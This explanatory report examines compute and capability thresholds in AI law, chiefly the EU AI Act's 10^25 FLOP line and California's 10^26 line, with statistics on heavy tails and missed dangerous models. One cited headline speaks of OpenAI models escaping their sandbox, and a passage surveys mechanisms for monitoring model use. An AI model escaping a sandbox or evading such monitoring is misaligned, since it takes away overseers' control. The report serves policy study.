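# Compute and capability thresholds in AI regulation, and how to detect underestimated tail risk

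## What thresholds measure and what a tail is

Several governments and about a dozen AI companies now sort AI models by thresholds. A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a model's developer takes on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or protecting it against theft. Most thresholds are based on either the amount of computation used to develop a model or the dangerous things it can do in tests. They apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. These models have a wide range of skills, including some that criminals or hostile states could use.

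These duties have to apply before anyone sees harm. Defences against a biological attack or a serious cyberattack take time to build, and once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them. Yet nobody can measure the danger of a new model directly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Regulators partly get around this by using a proxy, which they can measure early and which tends to rise when danger rises.

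### Compute, capability and risk

The most common stand-in in law is training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. FLOP is a total, like miles driven, whereas FLOP per second is a speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of those chips running at full speed, which real training runs don't sustain.

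A compute threshold applies a rule to a model once its training compute passes a stated number. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute thresholds are appealing mostly for practical reasons. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Evading the threshold is also hard, because with a given set of techniques, training with less compute produces a weaker model.

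Training compute measures risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but still call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

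A capability threshold is tied more directly to danger than a compute threshold is. It applies once someone judges that a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Company safety frameworks mostly use thresholds of this kind. The drawback is that testers need a working model and enough skill at elicitation (drawing out the model's best performance) to find the ability if it is there.

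A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm directly, rather than through a proxy. Other industries have such thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

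Bengio and colleagues note that AI companies' frameworks typically contain no such numbers. OpenAI's framework does give a size of harm (thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage) but no probability, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows what filling the gap would involve. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. In a made-up example, a thousand attempts a year with a 1% success rate and $10 million of damage per success would come to $100 million a year. The inputs are hard to estimate, and if each of the three could be ten times too low, the product could be a thousand times too low. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs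 as illustrative priors, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number.

The easiest measures to take are the least informative about danger, and the most relevant one can barely be measured. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Compute would serve as a first filter to identify the models that deserve a closer look.

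### Misses and false alarms

Any of these thresholds can misclassify models in two ways. It can miss a model that is dangerous in the sense the rule intends, or raise a false alarm by covering a harmless one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls these errors false negatives and false positives. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

A threshold could avoid both errors only if harmless and dangerous models never overlapped on the measured quantity, and on compute they do overlap. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with the compute used in ordinary business and academic work. A single academic experiment used enough compute to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. The study concerns controls on access to compute, but training thresholds face the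 same difficulty, because a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also cover a great deal of legitimate work. Even a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed a threshold like Europe's by the end of 2028.

A miss can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to paperwork, testing, delay and perhaps unnecessary security, which may be enough to make a small company abandon a product. Still, the burden has a rough limit, and the error can be corrected. The AI Act, for example, lets a provider argue that a model above the line poses no systemic risk. After a miss, nobody has a duty to look for the risk, so the error may stay hidden until the harm occurs. That harm can be very large. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier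 AI, deal with risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

This imbalance can justify scrutinising models that are very probably harmless. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that scrutinising a model costs 1 unit, a miss costs 1,000, and scrutiny would reliably prevent the harm. Scrutiny is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%, so even a model that is 99.8% likely to be harmless would be worth checking.

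This doesn't justify setting the threshold at zero. Scrutiny doesn't reliably prevent harm, and the less it prevents, the smaller the difference in harm between missing a dangerous model and catching it. False alarms also use up evaluators' attention. The Frontier Model Forum worries about inundating evaluators with large models that have only benign capabilities, and an overloaded evaluator is more likely to miss a dangerous one.

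Compute thresholds are also harder to set because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute produces, keeps improving. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous ability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would require between about 1.7 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year from now. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models unless regulators lower it.

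### What a tail is

The number of models a threshold wrongly exempts depends much more on the most extreme models below it than on the average one. The tail of a probability distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme values. Some tails thin out so fast that they can almost be ignored, which is true of human weight but not of wealth. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) notes that no human being weighs as much as ten average adults, but a single person can be richer than the poorest two billion people together.

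A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values are much more likely than under a normal, bell-shaped curve. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) defines this formally as the probability of exceeding a value x shrinking more slowly, as x grows, than the exponential e^(−sx) for positive s. The tail of a normal curve shrinks faster than any such exponential, roughly as e^(−x²/2). *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that when tails are thin, no single observation can change the overall statistics much once the sample is large. Rare observations largely determine those statistics when tails are heavy, so a long record without an extreme event may just mean that one hasn't happened yet.

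If harm from AI models is heavy-tailed, like wealth rather than body weight, one dangerous model that a regulator misses could do more harm than all of its false alarms combined. It is not known whether harm is distributed this way. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) derives a heavy-tailed distribution of losses from a toy model in which losses are zero until some property of a system crosses a critical value, and then jump. But the derivation assumes that losses can grow without limit just past the critical value, which is close to assuming the heavy tail itself, and the paper contains no data on real systems.

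Forecasters can get a tail wrong in several ways, two of which recur in AI regulation. One is tail truncation, which means treating outcomes beyond some point as impossible or negligible when they are not. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% range for the capability of next year's best model, and an official might then prepare only for outcomes inside that range, even though the forecast implies a 10% chance that the capability will fall outside it.

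Overfitting means fitting a statistical model so closely to past data that it predicts new data badly. A compute threshold that separates every dangerous AI model from every harmless one when it is drafted may do so only because it was fitted to a handful of examples. Heim and Koessler similarly warn that scaling laws, the regularities that connect compute to loss, were found in past data and are not guaranteed to persist.

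The two errors can reinforce each other. A forecaster who fits a curve too closely to past data will find only small gaps between the data and the curve. The forecaster may then take those gaps as evidence that surprises are small, and so underestimate how thick the tail is.

Discussions of AI risk use "tail" for at least three different things, and it's easy to slide between them:

- **An outlying model** is far more capable, or more dangerous, than other models with similar training compute. Better data or algorithms can produce one, and so can work after the main training run, which Heim and Koessler put at the equivalent of up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Extra computation while a model is answering can do it too, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime attaches any obligation to that.
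- **A rare behaviour** belongs to a single model. It might be a harmful action that the model takes once in a million requests. Ten thousand test runs would very probably never show it. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week; if each sent one request, the behaviour would turn up about 700 times a week.
- **A capability jump** is a gain between successive models well above what the earlier trend predicted. The extreme value here is a difference between two models, so it can happen even if neither model stands out among its contemporaries and neither ever behaves oddly.

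The size of a jump in capability depends on what one measures. Anterola and colleagues compile results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. No model from before 2026 finished it, but two models released in April 2026 did: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. These completions suggest a sudden jump, but the average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 22 for each of the two April models. The success rates are also uncertain because ten attempts are very few. A result of 2 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

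These tails also differ greatly in how much evidence is available. Testers can run one model thousands of times to look for rare behaviour. In a search for outlying models, each model is only one data point. Each new generation of models provides only one observation of a jump, so estimates of jumps depend heavily on forecasts and on how well those forecasts score afterwards.

### The same line under two curves

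If a single number could express the capability of each model below a compute line, and danger began 3 standard deviations above the average for those models, the share of misses would be the share of models that scored at least that high. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread around an average.)

If capability follows a normal curve, the answer is 0.135%, or about 1 model in 740. Now replace the normal curve with a Student t curve with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 3, so dividing by √3 gives it the same spread as a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The share of models more than k standard deviations above the average is then

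1/2 − (1/π) × [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)]

which for k = 3 comes to about 0.69%, or 1 model in 144. Moving the danger point further out changes the comparison drastically.

| Danger begins at | Normal curve | Student t curve, same variance | t share relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.9 times |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.135% | 0.69% | 5 times |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.003% | 0.31% | about 100 times |
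| 5 standard deviations | 0.00003% | 0.16% | about 5,600 times |

These figures show how much the answer depends on the assumed shape. They are not estimates for real models, whose capabilities may follow neither curve and may not fit on a single scale.

The choice between the normal and t curves can reverse a regulator's decision, even when the average and spread are the same. Under the earlier assumptions, scrutiny is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds 0.1%. With the danger point at 5 standard deviations, a regulator who trusts the normal curve would check no models below the line, while one who trusts the t curve would check them all.

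Past models might not show who was right, either. At 2 standard deviations, the heavy-tailed curve looks, if anything, slightly safer than the other. A regulator who had examined 100 models drawn from the heavy-tailed curve would have about an even chance of having seen none beyond 3 standard deviations (0.9931^100 is about 0.5).

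## The European Union's 10^25 line

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning those who develop a model and place it on the EU market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. These heavier duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says it can now impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover and order a model's withdrawal from the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most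 advanced models and concerned security and external evaluation.

### From presumption to duty

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is therefore capability, and compute determines who has the burden of proof. The provider of a model above the line must show that it doesn't belong in the category, while the Commission must make the case for including a model below the line.

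The lawmakers explained the threshold in Recital 111, in the Act's preamble. They described training compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability, and 10^25 as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the line, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over 10^25, the two weeks start then, so the Commission can learn of a model before it has been trained. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking the model's compute in case it crosses the line later. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission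 bases its enforcement on them.

When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model is an exception. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished, to show that the model won't match the most capable models. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

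The European Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a moving group rather than a fixed level of ability. A company that trains a model in 2026 to the standard of the best models of 2024 could argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. That is reasonable if society has since adapted to the older abilities, but much less so if those abilities include helping someone to make a pathogen, which remains dangerous even when newer models do it better.

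### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must find, based on criteria in Annex XIII, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 gives examples of these criteria: the size or quality of the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use.

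The Commission's power to designate models is the Act's main protection against an outlying model, but it works only after someone has noticed the model. A provider above the line has duties as soon as its model crosses it, whereas a designated provider has them only once the Commission informs it of the decision. Six months later, the designated provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

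Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and hand it over on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission therefore can't count on having the provider's test results for an open-source model below the 10^25 line, even though nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. However, outside researchers can download such a model and test it themselves, which they can't do with a closed one.

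### Counting to 10^25

A provider's total should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with exceptions the European Commission lists in its guidelines.

| Providers count | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
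| Training any existing weights that they build into the model | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during training |
| | Experiments that help only through what the researchers learn |

For large language models in which every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) works on every piece of text, a simple formula approximates the main part of the count:

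C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

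6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would put the true figure between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25, still clearly above the threshold. The margin matters more for models close to the threshold. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25. A model trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters.

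Providers can instead estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

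Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model, so a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The guidelines include an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with only 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

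### When someone else modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the model has systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

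The European Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for large models than for small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are likely to reach a third of the original model's training compute at present, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule measures the compute used to modify a model, but a modification that uses little compute can still change the model a great deal, as Heim and Koessler's estimate for work after the main training run suggests.

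The one-third rule can also leave a gap for models that start just below the threshold. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the line, but the addition is less than a third of the original. Under the one-third rule alone, the company wouldn't be a provider and would have nothing to notify, and the original developer's model never crossed the line. The same can happen with any starting model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a company is a provider.

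### How many models are above it

The most widely used outside data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of AI models. Two secondary reports of those data, both published on the website Tech Jacks Solutions in spring 2026, give different counts of models above 10^25 FLOP. According to the first, 12 "notable" models in Epoch's public database had crossed that line by April. The later report, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), gives a count of more than 30, which it attributes to another outlet's account of an Epoch update.

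The two figures probably count different things, since the number of models is unlikely to have risen from 12 to more than 30 in about a month. The lower figure covers only "notable" models, while the higher one seems to cover every model that Epoch estimates to be over the line. The higher figure is probably closer to what the law covers, since the Act makes no exception for models that aren't notable, but neither report is a sound basis for an exact total.

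Even a perfect count of Epoch's entries wouldn't show how many models legally count as having systemic risk. It would include models not placed on the EU market and models whose providers had successfully argued for an exception, and it would omit any designated below the line. The authoritative source would be the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

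### A number under review

The consolidated text of Article 51 as at 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and uses the same method of classification. That text includes the amendments of the Digital Omnibus, a package that revised other parts of the Act.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure it can adopt without reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, but there is no deadline and no formula for calculating the new number.

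Pressure to change the threshold has been building for more than a year. In July 2025, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that the Commission would brief member states on an update that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year. The Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

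Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, which means it quadruples each year. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models therefore has to rise, and the paper cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26. A threshold meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability has to fall, because that ability takes less compute to produce each year.

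If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B and any other model between the old line and the new one would no longer be covered automatically, and the Commission would have to designate the dangerous ones individually. It could prepare by developing better criteria and benchmarks for systemic risk. But according to LexisNexis, the same internal note listed the systemic-risk criteria among the items to de-prioritise, though it was unclear whether that meant dropping them for the year. Raising the threshold without improving the criteria would make the Commission more likely to miss dangerous models.

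### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on the grounds that developers can measure compute early, outsiders can check it, and it tends to rise with capability. The European system gives some indication of how well each claim holds in practice.

The strongest argument for the compute threshold is timing. The Commission can ask for notice before training starts, when people can only forecast the results of capability tests.

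Outside checks on developers' compute figures are possible in principle but haven't become part of the regulation. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. The records of chip-hours that cloud companies already keep for billing would help. Researchers have also built classifiers that recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested those classifiers against a developer trying to disguise a training run, and one cloud company's records don't show what a customer is doing elsewhere or on its own chips. Counters built into chips could be harder to evade, but would take years to develop and spread.

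The main dispute is over how well compute correlates with capability. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls compute thresholds shortsighted. As *Beyond Training* summarises her argument, the relation between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic. The same compute produces different abilities at different times, and more compute doesn't always bring more risk, so a model below the line can be more dangerous than one above it. She adds that capability depends partly on how people use a model after training.

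Heim and Koessler can accept much of this, since they want compute only as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Such a filter can be useful despite many errors, as long as dangerous models are reasonably likely to be above the line. An unstable relation is then a reason to update the threshold regularly rather than abandon it.

Hooker's objection still has force after this reply, because the later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter caught but never cover a dangerous one that it missed. Regular updating is also harder to carry out than to recommend. The threshold, which Bertuzzi says is based on the technology of late 2023, was still in place in July 2026.

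Her criticism is less convincing as a case for having no compute threshold. Capability tests take time and skilled people, so a regulator has to choose which models to test first, and compute is one of the few things it can know about all of them in advance. Erben and colleagues defend the European threshold and want it updated, while others, such as Pistillo and colleagues, accept thresholds only alongside capability tests and monitoring after release. *Beyond Training* similarly treats thresholds as a useful first screen that is insufficient on its own, which seems right on the evidence so far. How much the screen misses depends on which ways of gaining capability the compute count leaves out.

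### Computation at the time of use

A user can improve a model's performance without any more training by having it reason at length before it answers, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it did much more computation while answering. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the European threshold. These round numbers are illustrative, and the real trade-off surely varies between tasks.

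The extra computation costs money every time someone uses the model, which limits the danger from mass use much more than the danger from an attacker who needs only one very good answer.

This gap mainly affects which models the law covers. Once a model is over the line, the provider must assess the model's risks throughout its life, including risks that appear only with heavy computation at the time of use. The Commission can also consider autonomy and access to tools when it designates a model, but use alone doesn't automatically put a model over the line.

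*Beyond Training*, a paper Ansari published in September 2026, examines what regulators could do about this. Ansari identified twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He used documentation from four commercial vendors to rate each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale. The technical basis for fifteen of them is already in production somewhere.

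"In production" means only that a company sells or uses the underlying technology, which may be far from what a regulator would need. None of the twenty was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the controls inside it, although controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one point on the other two.

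### Distillation

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities. The smaller model's provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model, but does have to count the compute used to generate the outputs, unless those outputs are publicly accessible.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so this takes roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, which takes another 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15% of the threshold. This excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

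If every distilled model inherited its parent's full compute, many small, harmless models would exceed the threshold. A developer using somebody else's model also may not know how much compute went into it. But excluding the parent's compute makes the count least informative about the models that gained the most from a larger one. A regulator could instead ask for capability tests of any model distilled from one with systemic risk, which would avoid adding up compute across several generations.

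The Commission's rules for counting compute cover other shortcuts better. *Beyond Training* cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to stay under a training threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and expanding a small model into a larger one. Under the Commission's rules, a provider that builds existing weights into its model must count the compute used to produce them. That should solve much of the problem, provided the provider knows the figures and reports them honestly.

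### Small and specialised models

*Small models, big threats*, the January 2026 study of low-compute threats, found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Its author, Prateek Puri of the research institute RAND, used results for more than 5,000 open models.

This supports Hooker's claim that the relation between compute and capability is unstable, but less strongly than it first appears. Puri measured the models' size, not their training compute. As the Commission's examples show, developers can make a small model better by training it on far more data, so a tenfold fall in size may come with a much smaller fall in compute. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the benchmarks.

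The other part of the study simulated harmful campaigns, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion. Puri took the scale of each from a real case and broke it down into pieces of text, images and audio. He then measured how much compute it took to generate each piece on a single Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the uncertain inputs at random to get a range of estimates. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the campaigns, even at the high estimates.

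All of the simulated models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, which nearly guarantees that they fall below the European threshold. By the 6 × P × D formula, a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach it, and the largest training set among the Commission's examples is 36 trillion tokens.

The simulation shows that such campaigns are cheap to run, but it doesn't show that they would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough, though he cites experiments in which people could identify synthetic speech only about 60% of the time. The harms he studied also differ from the catastrophes that motivate many of the rules for frontier models. The study is good evidence that a training threshold won't stop AI-assisted fraud, but much weaker evidence about whether a small model could help someone build a biological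 weapon.

The European rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so they can miss dangerous specialised ones. In its guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to simulate weather or physical systems, which is not general-purpose because it can't generate language, images or video and can do only a narrow set of tasks. By the same reasoning, a model that only designs proteins would normally be outside the category. The Commission couldn't then designate it as having systemic risk, however dangerous its designs were and however much compute was used to train it.

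## The 10^26 line in American law and the models beneath it

American rules briefly had a separate compute threshold for specialised biological models. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, companies had to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal government now has a test of cyber skills instead of a compute threshold. The 10^26 figure remained in use because California's lawmakers had already borrowed it.

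The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European one. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European threshold but falls well short of the American one. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his executive order, so its drafters couldn't have tested what a model of that size could do.

### From a federal order to a state law

California's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 the two conditions covered much the same models. On the European Commission's example chip, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $112 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. But computation gets cheaper, and at $1 an hour a developer could have reached 10^26 for $56 million and stayed exempt.

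Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of the bill. But a state agency could have replaced the compute figure by regulation, according to the bill's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, was worried about what this report calls misses. His veto message objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

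Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). LawAI, a legal research institute, urged the experts to support regular updating of thresholds in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). It warned that better algorithms, distillation and more computation during use could all make models below a threshold worth including. It also predicted that Californian laws would include no means of updating unless somebody championed it, which turned out to be largely right. LawAI said SB 1047 had also lacked one, apart from an inflation adjustment, but this seems to overlook the agency's power over the compute figure.

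### What SB 53 covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its definitions appear in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

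Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also provides for reporting serious incidents to the state and protects employees who report violations.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Unlike the European Commission's guidelines, the definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The same model could therefore have a noticeably larger total under the European guidelines than under California's definition. For example, generating 30 trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the European threshold.

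California's definition also seems to leave a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose the first company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company appears to count as a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, at least 10^26 FLOP.

Legislators added the revenue test in July 2025. In its analysis at the time, the Assembly's privacy committee said the purpose was to avoid over-burdening smaller startups, and the figure was $100 million. A later analysis by the same committee lists the changes that followed to meet opponents' concerns:

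- The revenue figure rose to $500 million.
- Foundation models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill.
- A requirement for independent audits from 2030 disappeared.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust definitions by regulation.

Only developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test have the full set of duties, so adding the revenue test could only shrink the group. It reduces false alarms among small companies but increases misses. California also has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold.

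The legislature knew that it was accepting this risk. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need more legislation.

In place of the Attorney General's power, SB 53 has an annual review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions. The legislature can ignore its recommendations. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, comments from outsiders, whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on these practical criteria, and a capability test does badly. None of the criteria directly addresses how many dangerous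 models the definition misses.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laws passed in New York and Illinois as inspired by SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. An earlier version of the New York bill also covered smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build, a provision aimed at models distilled from a larger one, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Illinois' SB 315 requires the independent audits that California dropped, and Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that they will be annual and begin in 2028.

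### Frontier models under 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some at the frontier.

If he is right, SB 53's definition of a frontier model is out of date, because it leaves out some of the leading models of 2026. The Department of Technology has instructions to keep the definition accurate, so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

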